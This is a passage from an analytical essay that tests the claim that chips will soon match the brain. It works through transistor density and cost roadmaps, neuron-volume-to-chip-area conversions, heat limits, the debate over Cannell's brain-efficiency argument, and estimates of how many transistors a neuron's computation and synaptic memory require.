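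N2 has reached about a quarter of that density, and A14 should reach roughly 30% of it in the target year. Even if TechInsights' high estimate for N2 is correct, A14 would reach only 385 MTr/mm². NVIDIA's chips are also behind. Rubin's dies average just under 200 MTr/mm², four times the essay's starting point, with two years left until the target year.

The projection was probably too high even by the roadmap it relied on. The IRDS forecast that the finest parallel lines on a chip would be 16 nm apart by 2028. A standard cell five of these spacings tall would be 80 nm high, and by Bohr's formula it would need a gate pitch of about 18 nm to reach 1,000 MTr/mm². The reported gate pitch has shrunk by only about a fifth in seven years, from 57 nm for N7 to 45 nm for N2.

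If each new node raises density by 20%, reaching 1,000 MTr/mm² from A14's density would take six or seven more nodes. At two to three years per node, chips would reach that density in the 2040s, long after the target date.

### Stacked transistors

When transistors stop shrinking, engineers plan to stack them. At present, the two complementary kinds of transistor in a logic cell sit side by side. In a complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, one kind sits directly on top of the other. The IRDS edition behind the 2021 projection already forecast that density gains after 2028 would come from building upwards. The Belgian research centre imec, which develops manufacturing techniques with the large chipmakers, has projected that CFETs will arrive in the early 2030s. Intel, Samsung and TSMC showed experimental versions in 2023.

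They won't affect the next few years. Every process on TSMC's roadmap to 2029 still has a single layer of transistors.

When CFETs arrive, they can at most halve the area of a cell. The actual reduction will be smaller because wires still have to reach the lower transistor. A perfect doubling of density would equal 2.5 years of progress on the old trend, or nearly four nodes at 20% per node. It would raise A14's density to about 600 MTr/mm², still well short of a billion transistors per square millimetre.

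Stacking more layers of logic would increase the number of transistors further. The 2021 essay described a hypothetical chip 30 mm on a side and 4 mm thick, with 100 layers of logic, each with a billion transistors per square millimetre. It would have about 100 trillion transistors, as many as the low estimate for synapses in a human brain. With layers as dense as A14, the same chip would have 26 to 29 trillion. In support of the idea, the essay noted that manufacturers already sold flash memory with 144 layers.

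The comparison with flash memory is weaker than it looks because logic circuits are harder to stack. Flash makers deposit many identical layers, then etch holes through them to form cells on every layer at once. Logic circuits have a different pattern on each layer, so a manufacturer would have to print each one separately, and each added layer would cost nearly as much as the first. Heat would also be hard to remove from the middle of the stack. These problems don't rule out such a chip in the long run, but the proposal is about what physics permits, and no company has scheduled one.

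Manufacturers already stack finished chips, which is an easier way to build upwards. TSMC (2026) expects to offer A14 chips bonded on top of other A14 chips in 2029. This doubles the number of transistors on a given area of circuit board, but it also uses twice as much silicon, so it doesn't reduce the cost of each transistor.

### What happens to the cost of a transistor

For most of the industry's history, a denser process also made each transistor cheaper. Manufacturers make chips on wafers, which are round slices of silicon, and charge by the wafer. If density rises by 20% and the wafer price rises by less than 20%, each transistor gets cheaper.

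In early 2025 there were widespread reports that TSMC would charge $30,000 for an N2 wafer. Jones disputed them. TechInsights had calculated from TSMC's accounts that 3 nm wafers sold in volume for thousands of dollars under $20,000, although customers had insisted beforehand that they would cost $20,000 to $25,000. He expected N2 wafers to cost less than $30,000, at least for large buyers. At the rumoured price, an N2 wafer would cost over 1.5 times as much as a 3 nm wafer for 1.15 times the density, so each transistor would cost at least 30% more.

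Jones had a good record on this question, and his reasoning about what customers would accept seems sensible. But his estimate doesn't imply that transistors are getting cheaper. If a 3 nm wafer cost a hypothetical $18,000, any N2 wafer price above $20,700 would raise the cost per transistor, even one far below $30,000.

IT之家 reported in November 2026 that wafer prices were expected to rise by up to 20% in 2027. A full 20% increase would cancel the savings per transistor from A14's higher density. Even if A14 wafers sold for no more than N2 wafers after the increase, a transistor on A14 would cost about as much as one on N2 does today.

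These are prices, though, and TSMC's prices are well above its costs. Its gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so production costs were about a third of revenue. Demand for AI processors is high and rivals are weak. A strong competitor or a fall in demand could make transistors cheaper again without any change in density.

### Getting to 10¹⁴ transistors

A package with 10¹⁴ transistors, the low estimate for the number of synapses in the brain, would have about 298 times as many transistors as Rubin, which has 336 billion.

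That is 8.2 doublings, which would take about 20 years at 2.5 years each, until around 2047. But if each new node adds 20% to density, the same growth takes about 31 nodes (1.2³¹ ≈ 285). That is 62 years at one node every two years, or 93 years at one every three. Both calculations hold the area of silicon in the package fixed, and they differ by several decades only because they assume different rates of density improvement. Recent evidence supports the slower rate.

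Machines with 10¹⁴ transistors already exist, so neither date is a prediction of when the first one will be built. About 300 Rubin packages, or slightly more than four of NVIDIA's racks, have that many transistors.

The machine also doesn't need an especially large amount of silicon, so nobody has to wait for a denser process to build it. The dies in 300 packages have a total area of about half a square metre. About 60 of these dies fit on a wafer, so the machine needs about ten wafers, which would cost $200,000 at $20,000 each. The finished packages cost far more because manufacturers have to discard faulty dies, and buyers also pay for memory, assembly and NVIDIA's profit.

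Package area is also growing faster than transistor density. TSMC now makes packages with 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print as one chip (the reticle limit), and it plans to reach 14 times in 2028. That would increase the area by a factor of 2.5, while A14 increases density by a factor of 1.2 over roughly the same period. The 2028 package would have room for about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Ten dies like Rubin's would have 1.7 trillion transistors, so 60 such packages would be enough for 10¹⁴ transistors. For 2029, TSMC plans a wafer-sized system with 40 times the reticle limit.

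Density therefore affects a machine's size, cost and energy use much more than it affects whether someone can assemble 10¹⁴ transistors. Energy use is improving somewhat faster than density. TSMC promises that A14 will use 25 to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed. For a machine with a fixed number of transistors, two steps of that size would cut power roughly in half, whereas two 20% increases in density would cut silicon area by less than a third.

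## What goes wrong when a neuron's volume is compared with a chip's area?

In the argument's second premise, the number of transistors per neuron, N, is the transistor density D multiplied by a chip area A. Estimates of D agree fairly well, but A is much harder to choose because a neuron fills a volume, which doesn't correspond to any particular area.

To turn the volume into an area, a forecaster has to divide it by the thickness of a chip:

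N = D × V / t

Here V is the neuron's volume and t is the thickness of the chips that would fill it. Many versions of the comparison omit t but still depend on its value.

### Five answers from one density

The calculations below all use 313 transistors per square micrometre (µm²), the high estimate for TSMC's N2 process, which favours the optimistic forecaster.

The simplest method is to use the area of the cell body, the rounded part of the neuron that contains the nucleus, as seen from above. A cell body 15 µm across covers 177 µm², enough for about 55,000 transistors. But cell bodies in the human cortex range from 15 to 30 µm across, according to Jain (2024) in *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, and one 30 µm across would have room for 221,000 transistors.

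This method leaves out the neuron's branches, which take up far more room than its cell body. A forecaster can include them by dividing the whole brain's volume by its number of neurons. A 1.2-litre brain with 86 billion neurons has about 14,000 cubic micrometres (µm³) per neuron. A cube of that volume is 24 µm on a side, and one face has room for about 180,000 transistors.

The forecaster can also fill the 14,000 µm³ with chips, but then has to decide how thick they are. A standard wafer is 775 µm thick, nearly all of it plain silicon that keeps the wafer from breaking. Manufacturers grind chips down to around 40 µm for stacking. The transistors lie within the top micrometre.

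| What the forecaster measures | Chip thickness | Transistors per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cell body 15 µm across, seen from above | not considered | 55,000 |
| One face of a 14,000 µm³ cube | not considered | 180,000 |
| 14,000 µm³ filled with full wafers | 775 µm | 5,600 |
| 14,000 µm³ filled with thinned chips | 40 µm | 110,000 |
| 14,000 µm³ filled with bare transistor layers | 1 µm | 4.4 million |

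Chip thickness affects the result most. The last three rows use the same neuron and the same density, yet the highest result is 775 times the lowest. Using the lower estimate of N2's density would reduce every row by only a quarter. Assuming chips are 30 µm thick instead of 40 µm raises the result as much as all the density gains on TSMC's roadmap to 2029.

The figure of 4.4 million is the least realistic because it leaves no room for the wires that transistors need to compute anything. The wiring on a modern chip adds several micrometres of thickness. If the transistors and wiring together are 10 µm thick, the figure drops to 440,000.

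The cube has a different problem. Using one face of it amounts to choosing a chip thickness of 24 µm just because the cube is that tall. The result also depends on how the forecaster groups the neurons. A cube with the volume of the whole brain is 10.6 cm on a side, and one face has room for 3.5 trillion transistors, or 41 per neuron. The same method gives 180,000 per neuron when each neuron is its own cube, and neither figure is the number of transistors that would fit in the brain's volume.

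### What the average neuron hides

The average of 14,000 µm³ per neuron depends on an uncertain neuron count. Goriely (2024) pointed out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that a sample of four male brains can only place the average count for men between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same method on five elderly women and gave a range of 61 to 73 billion, with brain mass per neuron varying from 14 to 22 nanograms. Estimates of the brain's volume also differ, and *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives about 1,350 cm³. These uncertainties change the average volume per neuron by less than a factor of two.

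Differences between parts of the brain matter much more. The human cerebellum has 80% of the brain's neurons, and most of these are granule cells, which are among the smallest. *The elephant brain in numbers* puts 16.3 billion human neurons in the cortex and only 0.7 billion outside the cortex and cerebellum. *The evolution of human-type consciousness* gives the cerebellum about one-eighth of the brain's volume and the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, about four-fifths. The neocortex's share must include the white matter beneath it, which is mostly long-distance fibres.

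Combining these figures gives very different amounts of space per neuron. In the row for the rest of the brain, the volume is calculated from its mass, 117.7 g, on the assumption that a gram of tissue fills one cubic centimetre.

| Part of the brain | Neurons | Volume per neuron | Transistors per neuron, 40 µm chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 2,200 µm³ | 17,000 |
| Cerebral cortex and its white matter | 16.3 billion | 59,000 µm³ | 460,000 |
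| Everything else | 0.7 billion | 170,000 µm³ | 1.3 million |

The average of 110,000 is not accurate for any of these groups. It is more than six times too high for cerebellar neurons and about four times too low for cortical neurons. The cortical figure is also rough, because the number of cortical neurons varies from person to person. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies with average counts of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons, and in each study some people had at least twice as many as others.

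### A cubic millimetre of cortex

The best check on these averages is a piece of tissue that researchers have mapped nearly completely. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the cells in a 1.05 mm³ sample of human cortex in three dimensions, using electron microscope images of more than 5,000 slices, each about 34 nm thick. The sample contained 16,087 neurons, twice as many supporting cells (glia), and about 150 million synapses.

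Each neuron therefore had about 65,000 µm³ of tissue, close to the 59,000 µm³ in the table. The agreement is partly luck, since the table's figure includes all the white matter and the sample was mostly grey matter. If each chip is 40 µm thick, 65,000 µm³ has room for about 510,000 transistors.

Branches fill most of that space. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found that axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, made up about 48% of the volume, dendrites about 26%, and glial branches another 15.5%. Cell bodies filled only 9.4%, so a forecaster who measures a cell body from above ignores more than nine-tenths of the tissue. These shares exclude the fluid between cells and the fatty sheaths around some axons. Many of the axons in any one neuron's 65,000 µm³ come from neurons elsewhere, so the figure is a neuron's share of the tissue, not the size of a compartment that a block of transistors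 could replace.

Surgeons removed the sample from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach diseased tissue underneath. It looked normal under a light microscope, though the researchers could not rule out subtle effects of the disease or its treatment. Its neuron density was about a third lower than earlier estimates for the same part of the brain.

Neuron density in the human cortex was nearly ten times lower than in comparable mouse cortex, so the volume comparison makes a human cortical neuron worth almost ten times as many transistors as a mouse one. Outside the cortex and cerebellum, an elephant has as many neurons as a person in nearly five times the mass of tissue, so each would be worth nearly five times as many transistors as a human one. A larger neuron may well do more work, but the geometry doesn't show that the work grows in proportion to the volume.

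### The same sum per synapse

Dividing the 1.05 mm³ by 150 million synapses gives 7 µm³ of tissue per synapse. The software missed some synapses and reported others that weren't there, but correcting for both errors gives 153 million, which barely changes the result.

The 7 µm³ available per synapse has room for 55 transistors if it is filled with chips 40 µm thick, three if it is filled with full-thickness wafers, and about 2,200 if it is filled with bare transistor layers. The synapse itself takes up only a small part of that volume. *An intelligent workflow for sub-nanoscale 3D reconstruction of intact synapses* puts most synapses at roughly 1 µm³, which has room for eight transistors with 40 µm chips, slightly more than the six that store one bit in SRAM.

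The sample has about 9,300 synapses per neuron, so 55 transistors per synapse is the same amount of silicon as 510,000 per neuron. A forecaster can make that silicon look ample by reporting the figure per neuron, or scarce by reporting the figure per synapse, since 55 transistors seems like few for a synapse that has to store and adjust its own strength.

### Why chips are flat and brains are not

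Filling a brain-sized box with chips also creates a heat problem. A transistor gives off heat when it switches, so a solid block of chips produces heat throughout its volume, but the heat can leave only through the surface. A block twice as wide, tall and deep produces eight times the heat but has only four times the surface. A single flat chip avoids this because a cooler can cover its entire face.

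In *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, AI researcher Jacob Cannell estimated that the graphics processors of 2021 gave off close to 1 watt per square millimetre. NVIDIA's later H100 draws up to 700 W and has an area of 814 mm², which gives about 0.86 W/mm².

A brain-sized stack of chips, each 40 µm thick, contains 30 square metres of silicon. If each square millimetre produced 1 W of heat, the stack would produce 30 megawatts. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives the brain's power as 15 to 25 W, so the stack would produce more than a million times as much heat in the same space.

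A 1.2-litre cube has a surface area of about 0.068 square metres. Even if engineers cooled all of it as intensely as the face of a graphics processor, they could remove only 68 kilowatts of heat. About one chip in 440 could run at full speed, which means about 250 working transistors per neuron instead of 110,000. Thinner chips would fit more transistors in the cube but would not raise the number working, because the cube's surface area would stay the same.

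Running the chips more slowly would greatly reduce the power they use for switching, which is proportional to how often the transistors switch. It would not stop transistors from leaking current when idle. Cannell notes that neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while processors run at around a billion cycles a second. Slowing the stack by that factor of a million would cut its switching power from 30 MW to 30 W, close to what a brain uses. But if leakage accounted for a tenth of the original power, it would still consume 3 MW at any speed.

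Another solution is to cool the stack from inside, as blood cools the brain. The cubic millimetre of cortex contained about 230 mm of blood vessels. If these ran parallel, they would be about 70 µm apart, so no part of the tissue is far from one. Engineers can similarly pump liquid through channels between stacked chips. Ruch, Brunschwiler and colleagues at IBM worked on dense, brain-inspired packaging, which they hoped would eventually fit a petaflop supercomputer (10¹⁵ operations per second) into the space of a desktop PC.

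However, cooling channels take up room. If each 40 µm chip needed a 1 mm gap for coolant (an illustrative figure), the 110,000 transistors per neuron would fall to about 4,200. This is why manufacturers have mostly stacked memory, which produces much less heat than logic.

### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Cannell argued, based on heat and wiring, that the brain is close to the best practical computer for about 10 W. If he is right, engineers can't expect to build something as small, cool and capable as a brain just by shrinking transistors further.

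The argument begins with Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information, which is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV) at room temperature. Cannell argued that practical machines need around 1 eV per bit, because a weaker signal would too often be lost in thermal noise.

He then modelled a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses this much energy to pass a bit to the next. Sending a bit reliably then takes about 100 femtojoules (1 fJ is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per millimetre, or about 10 fJ at a low voltage with extensive error correction. Both figures are close to what real wires on chips use. By the same rule, the brain's axons and dendrites would need about 1 W at 10 bits per second. He estimated another 0.1 to 1 W for the synapses, assuming that each performs roughly the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication. Since the brain uses only 10 to 20 W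 in total, he concluded that it has little waste left to remove.

The distance between memory and logic matters too. Suppose a graphics processor has to read 10¹⁵ bits of synaptic strengths from memory chips 3 cm away. At Cannell's figure for wire energy, reading them all once takes 3 kilojoules, so reading them a hundred times a second would need 300 kW. The brain avoids nearly all of this by keeping each strength in the synapse that uses it and sending only the neurons' outputs, which are far fewer, over long distances. Rabaey (2022), in *Of Brains and Computers*, lists storing information where it is processed among the brain's design principles. A count of transistors per neuron leaves out the distance between memory and logic, which can change the power a machine needs by a factor of thousands.

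Cannell estimated that the brain is probably about 10 times wider than its synapses and wiring need it to be, and at most 100 times. He thought cooling was part of the reason. If a brain shrank to a tenth of its width, its wires would be a tenth as long and use a tenth of the energy, but its synapses would use as much as before. Its surface area would be a hundredth as large. He calculated that with the same power output and no active cooling, this smaller brain would reach about 1,180 kelvin (about 900 °C).

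He expected the same problem on chips. He thought the number of transistors per unit area could grow perhaps 100 times, but energy use could improve less than tenfold, so designers would have to leave much of a dense chip switched off or find extreme ways of cooling it. TSMC's next step, A14, doesn't yet fit this pattern. Its promised power savings slightly outweigh its gain in density, so the heat per square millimetre should fall by roughly a tenth.

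### What his critics said

Cannell's post prompted a prize contest on LessWrong for checking its claims. In the contest thread, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one commenter objected that the temperature calculation was for an object that loses heat only by radiation, as in space. Blood cools a brain and a heatsink cools a chip, both by direct contact. Cannell replied that he had only meant to show how hot the device would get without cooling.

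The commenter also suggested that shrinking a brain might not make it any hotter, because the wires would use less energy and the heat would have less far to travel. Cannell's answer, that the synapses' energy use wouldn't shrink with the wires, seems right. But by his own numbers, cooling seems to be a weak constraint on engineers. He put the heat leaving the brain at 1,000 watts per square metre, about a thousandth of his figure for graphics processors. At the processors' rate, 10 W could leave through a surface of 10 mm². A machine as energy-efficient as a brain could therefore be far smaller than one, though today's chips are nowhere near that efficient at comparable work.

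Other critics disputed the supposed limit on wires. DaemonicSigil argued in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but none for moving one. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Optical links and superconducting wires lose very little energy, and if they are impractical, that is an engineering problem that someone may solve. Cannell answered that his claim was only about conventional computers, and conceded that he should have said so more consistently.

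The physicist Steven Byrnes objected to dividing a wire into tiles, arguing that its resistance, capacitance and inductance fully determine its electrical behaviour. When the voltage at one end of a short wire changes, the rest changes almost in unison, so nothing copies the bit from one tile to the next. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, he wrote that reducing wiring losses a millionfold would be "very hard but not impossible".

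*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces a counterexample from a commenter called spxtr that refutes the idea of a universal minimum energy loss for wires. When a 1 W signal enters 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable, 0.094 W comes out at the far end. The cable could carry about 160 billion bits per second, so it loses around 0.05 fJ per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure. But the cable is more than 2 cm thick, so it doesn't help much with building a compact machine. Cannell accepted that larger signals can travel more efficiently, and said his concern was the trade-off between space and energy.

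The contest's organiser, a self-described layman, was initially very sympathetic to Cannell but ended up much more sceptical. The organiser thought the tile model was probably invalid but still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) records that Riedel, a physicist, had earlier reached a similar view, thinking it very unlikely that the brain's computation was anywhere near Landauer's limit.

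A more conventional model can also give energies below Cannell's figures. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* calculates the energy of a chip's wires from their number, length and capacitance and the square of the voltage. Its ranges for capacitance and voltage imply 0.2 to 72 fJ per millimetre for each wire, and the lowest value is a fiftieth of Cannell's 10 fJ.

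The critics have the stronger argument about fundamental limits, but this matters little to a forecast for the next few years. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold if it approached Landauer's limit. The hundredfold estimate is close to what Cannell expected, while a millionfold improvement would require technologies that no chipmaker has on its roadmap.

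Energy efficiency may not be essential. Another commenter in the prize thread pointed out that a machine with a person's abilities and a thousand times the brain's power consumption would still cost less per hour in electricity than the local minimum wage. At 20 kW and 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $2.40 an hour.

### A rough limit on physical size

The comparison is more useful in reverse. A forecaster can start with T, the number of transistors needed to do one neuron's work, and calculate how large the resulting machine must be:

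volume = 86 billion × T × t / D

With 40 µm chips and N2's density, a machine with T = 1,000 would need at least 11 cubic centimetres of silicon, a small fraction of a brain's volume. With T = 1 million, it would need 11 litres, or about nine times a brain's volume. If a neuron needs more than 110,000 transistors, a machine made from such chips can't be as small as a brain, however well engineers cool it. With fewer, the machine might fit, but only if there is also room for cooling, power supply and the connections between chips.

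Geometry doesn't determine T, so it can rule out a brain-sized machine but cannot show that one would work. Rabaey, who wrote a book-length comparison of the two kinds of hardware, still thought it "premature" to make educated statements about when a computer equals a brain.

The formula also assumes that every neuron has its own transistors. A processor that updates neurons in turn needs much less logic but just as much memory, because each synapse's strength must be stored separately. If all the chips in the stack were N2 SRAM, at 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, they would hold 6.7 bits in 7 µm³, the volume of tissue around each synapse. Cannell estimated that a synapse stores roughly 5 bits. A brain-sized block of SRAM, the fastest kind of memory, could therefore just about hold the synapse strengths, with almost no room left for the circuits that use them. Slower kinds of memory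 are denser and would leave more room.

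## How does the work of one neuron compare with the work of one transistor?

The argument's third premise depends on T, the number of transistors needed to do one neuron's work. Son in effect set T at 1. In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, Loeb (2015) objected to counts of this kind because a neuron's handling of information is "vastly more complex than one transistor or logical gate". He was right about that, but he gave no number for T.

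### What each of them does

A transistor passes or blocks a current according to the voltage on its gate at that moment. It does not store earlier voltages, so one bit of SRAM takes six transistors.

A pyramidal neuron, the most common type in the cortex, receives thousands of inputs. When a spike arrives at an excitatory synapse, it can open two kinds of receptor on the dendrite. AMPA receptors let in a current that fades within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors open fully only if the voltage around them is already raised, and their current lasts for tens of milliseconds. Several inputs arriving close together on one branch can therefore set off a local surge, called an NMDA spike, that is larger than the sum of their separate effects. If the same inputs were scattered across the cell, their effects would mostly add up.

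These signals spread along the dendrites to the cell body, while inhibitory synapses counteract them. When the neuron fires, the spike also travels back into the dendrites, where it can help strengthen synapses that were active just before the neuron fired.

A neuron therefore does some arithmetic, stores short-term memory in its voltages and long-term memory in its synapses, and adjusts its synapses as it learns. It makes more sense to compare a neuron with a circuit and its memory than with a single transistor. The size of that circuit depends on how much of the biology it has to reproduce.

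### Imitating a neuron with an artificial network

Researchers have tried to measure a neuron's complexity by training artificial neural networks to imitate it and finding how large a network is needed. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, applied this method to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex. The model had 12 kinds of ion channel in each section of dendrite, and the researchers sent random spikes to synapses all over the cell. The network received the same spikes and had to predict whether the neuron would fire in each millisecond.

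A network with a single hidden unit was enough to imitate a much simpler model of a neuron, which only adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. Imitating the detailed model took seven layers of 128 units. The published version of the paper, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives five to eight layers. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the detailed model, one layer of 128 units was enough, so most of the difficulty came from the way neighbouring inputs reinforce each other.

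ELSC, the researchers' institute in Jerusalem, described the result as 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons for each cortical neuron. This is not a transistor count, because a machine also has to store the network's parameters. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable parameters, nearly all of them weights, or about 10,000 for each artificial neuron.

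Beniaguev and colleagues called their network's size an upper bound, since a better design might do the same job with less. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that their own results were nearly as good with four layers. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) then found a better design, which matched the same simulated cell to the same standard with 8,104 parameters, about 1,100 times fewer than the original network.

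Spieler and colleagues did this by building two facts about neurons into their network. The original network had no memory, so it had to reprocess past inputs for every prediction. Theirs had about 20 memory units whose contents fade slowly, as a cell's voltage does. It also added up the inputs on each branch before combining the branches, which required information about which synapses were neighbours. When they scrambled that information, the predictions got worse.

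The need for seven layers therefore partly reflected how poorly one type of network suited the task. The smaller figure may not be the minimum either. But both networks imitated a cell whose synapses never changed, so neither includes the computation needed for learning. Both also had to meet a somewhat arbitrary standard of accuracy, an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.991. AUC is the chance that the network scores a random millisecond with a spike higher than a random one without. A neuron that fires once a second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a network with this AUC can still put spikes at the wrong times.

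The Jerusalem group has since compared species. PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* describes the design: models of 12 human and 12 rat cortical neurons, each run through 12,000 ten-second simulations. The researchers trained a network with three layers of 128 units on each neuron and measured how well it did. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), in *FCI neuron TCNs*, give the formula for their complexity index:

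index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

A neuron that the network predicts with an AUC of 0.999 scores 0, and one with an AUC of 0.9 scores 1. Human neurons scored as more complex than rat neurons, which BFHU's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* (2026) attributes to their richly branching dendrites and distinctive electrical properties. The ranking is useful to biologists, but nobody can convert it into a transistor count, because it measures how badly a network of fixed size performs, not how large a network would have to be to perform well. Spieler and colleagues have also greatly improved on this type of network.

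### Exclusive-or in a dendrite

Another approach is to look for particular functions that a neuron can compute. The best-known example is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. An ordinary artificial neuron can't compute XOR, because if either input alone is enough to make the neuron fire, both together push it further past the threshold.

For *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues recorded from living slices of human cortex and found an unusual kind of calcium spike in the dendrites. The spike was largest when the stimulus just reached the threshold, and stronger stimuli made it smaller. A dendrite with this property can respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both at once.

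The recordings showed the spikes, but the exclusive-or came from a computer model that the researchers built from the recordings, Medical Xpress (2020) reported. In that model, the cell body still fired in response to either input or both, according to the review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*. So the dendrite computes exclusive-or, but the neuron as a whole doesn't necessarily output the result. Matthew Larkum, who worked on the study, said in an interview published by the Berlin neuroscience centre ECN that almost nothing was known about such dendrites in other species, and that researchers still lacked information on how they behave in a working brain.

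*What can a neuron compute*, a preprint from June 2026, used a trained network as a stand-in for a simulated rat neuron to work out how to adjust the neuron's synapses for a given task. The simulated neuron learned to classify images and sounds far better than simple model neurons did. It also solved exclusive-or and ten-bit parity, the task of reporting whether an odd number of ten inputs are on. Removing the special properties of its dendrites made it perform much worse.

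These results rule out T = 1, but some of them barely affect a forecast that allows thousands of transistors per neuron. An exclusive-or gate made from four NAND gates has 16 transistors. Ten-bit parity takes nine such gates, or 144 transistors. Both tasks are famous because simple artificial neurons fail at them, but they are easy for digital logic. Image classification is more demanding, but the method that trained the neuron requires a complete mathematical model of the cell, which a real neuron doesn't have. *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation* (Bicknell and Häusser, 2021) partly addresses this problem with a learning rule derived from the physics of dendrites. In its simulations, single neurons learned tasks normally associated with networks just by adjusting their synapses.

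### How much a synapse stores

Memory may need more transistors than arithmetic does. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated how precisely a synapse can set its strength from synapse sizes, since bigger synapses are stronger. In a reconstructed piece of rat hippocampus, they compared synapses that the same axon had made on the same dendrite. These synapses have experienced the same activity, so they should have the same strength, and any difference in their sizes shows how imprecise the mechanism is. The differences were small enough to allow about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse.

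A later analysis, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or 4 to 10 distinguishable sizes, across several mammals and brain areas. For rat hippocampus, it gives 2.7 to 2.8 bits. The paper attributes the difference from the earlier estimate to different ways of estimating information. Cannell's 5 bits is close to the top of these estimates.

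New learning overwrites old, so a synapse with 26 possible strengths may provide less than 4.7 bits of usable memory. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* models this overwriting and finds that when a neuron has few synapses, the information each one can store hardly depends on how many strengths it has. When a neuron has many synapses, extra strengths help, but the capacity of each synapse falls as the number of synapses grows.

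The brain also stores information in the pattern of connections between neurons. According to *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, the choice of a partner for a new synapse can store as many bits as it takes to number the possible partners. Picking one of the 16,087 neurons in the cubic millimetre of human cortex that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped takes 14 bits, three times as many as the synapse's strength stores.

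These figures give a rough value for T. The mapped sample had about 9,300 synapses per neuron. At 2.7 to 4.7 bits each, storing their strengths would take 25,000 to 44,000 bits, or 150,000 to 260,000 transistors in SRAM, which uses six transistors per bit. If the machine also has to store a 14-bit address for every synapse, the total rises to as much as a million. Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) uses one transistor per bit, so it would need a sixth as many. A cortical neuron's memory therefore takes between 25,000 and a million transistors, not counting those needed for computation. The granule cells that make up most of the brain's neurons have only a few inputs each and would need far fewer.

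### How much of the biology matters?

The main evidence that neurons are simpler than they look comes from recordings of large groups of neurons. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) predicted each neuron's firing from a limited set of the other recorded neurons, chosen because they predict it best. The model assigns each input a weight, adds up the weights of the active inputs, and converts the total into a probability that the neuron fires. In this model, inputs can't reinforce each other as they do on a dendrite.

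In a recording of 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus, the model of a typical neuron needed 214 inputs and accounted for over 90% of the variability in the neuron's activity. The hippocampus models also predicted more than 99.8% of the three-way correlations, although Lynn had fitted them only to pairs. In the mouse visual cortex, 108 inputs accounted for 91% of the variability. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, where researchers can record almost the whole brain, five inputs accounted for 62%.

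Lynn's result seriously challenges the view that a brain model must include dendrites. But his "inputs" are neurons that were active at the same time, and they may have no synapses on the neuron being predicted. If 200 neighbours receive the same signals and compute the same complicated function, each will be easy to predict from the others. Lynn acknowledges that the weights may reflect shared influences. The worm, for which he had nearly all the real inputs, gave the lowest figure, which may be significant. His hippocampal recording also groups activity into 30-millisecond windows, while Beniaguev and colleagues required their network to be accurate to the millisecond.

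Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, argued that we can learn little about how a neuron produces its activity from a simple description of that activity. He constructed an imaginary neuron with two branches of three inputs each. It fires with a probability of 6%, plus 40 percentage points for each branch on which all three inputs are active. An additive model given the six separate inputs captures 55% of the available information about when the neuron fires. Given a summary of each branch, it captures 81%, and given one summary for the cell body, 99%. The neuron looks simpler when its inputs are summarized because the summaries leave out much of the information about them.

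That example doesn't explain away Lynn's result, however, because Dehghani's percentages are shares of the information that remains at each level, while Lynn's are shares of the neuron's total variability. A model can't account for 90% of the total unless at least 90% of the information remains. Dehghani is right that complicated dendrites could produce simple relations between neurons, but an engineer building a replacement needs only the right outputs. The engineer can't yet know whether the simple model would still give those outputs after the brain had learned something new, or if its inputs came from other simple models instead of real neurons.

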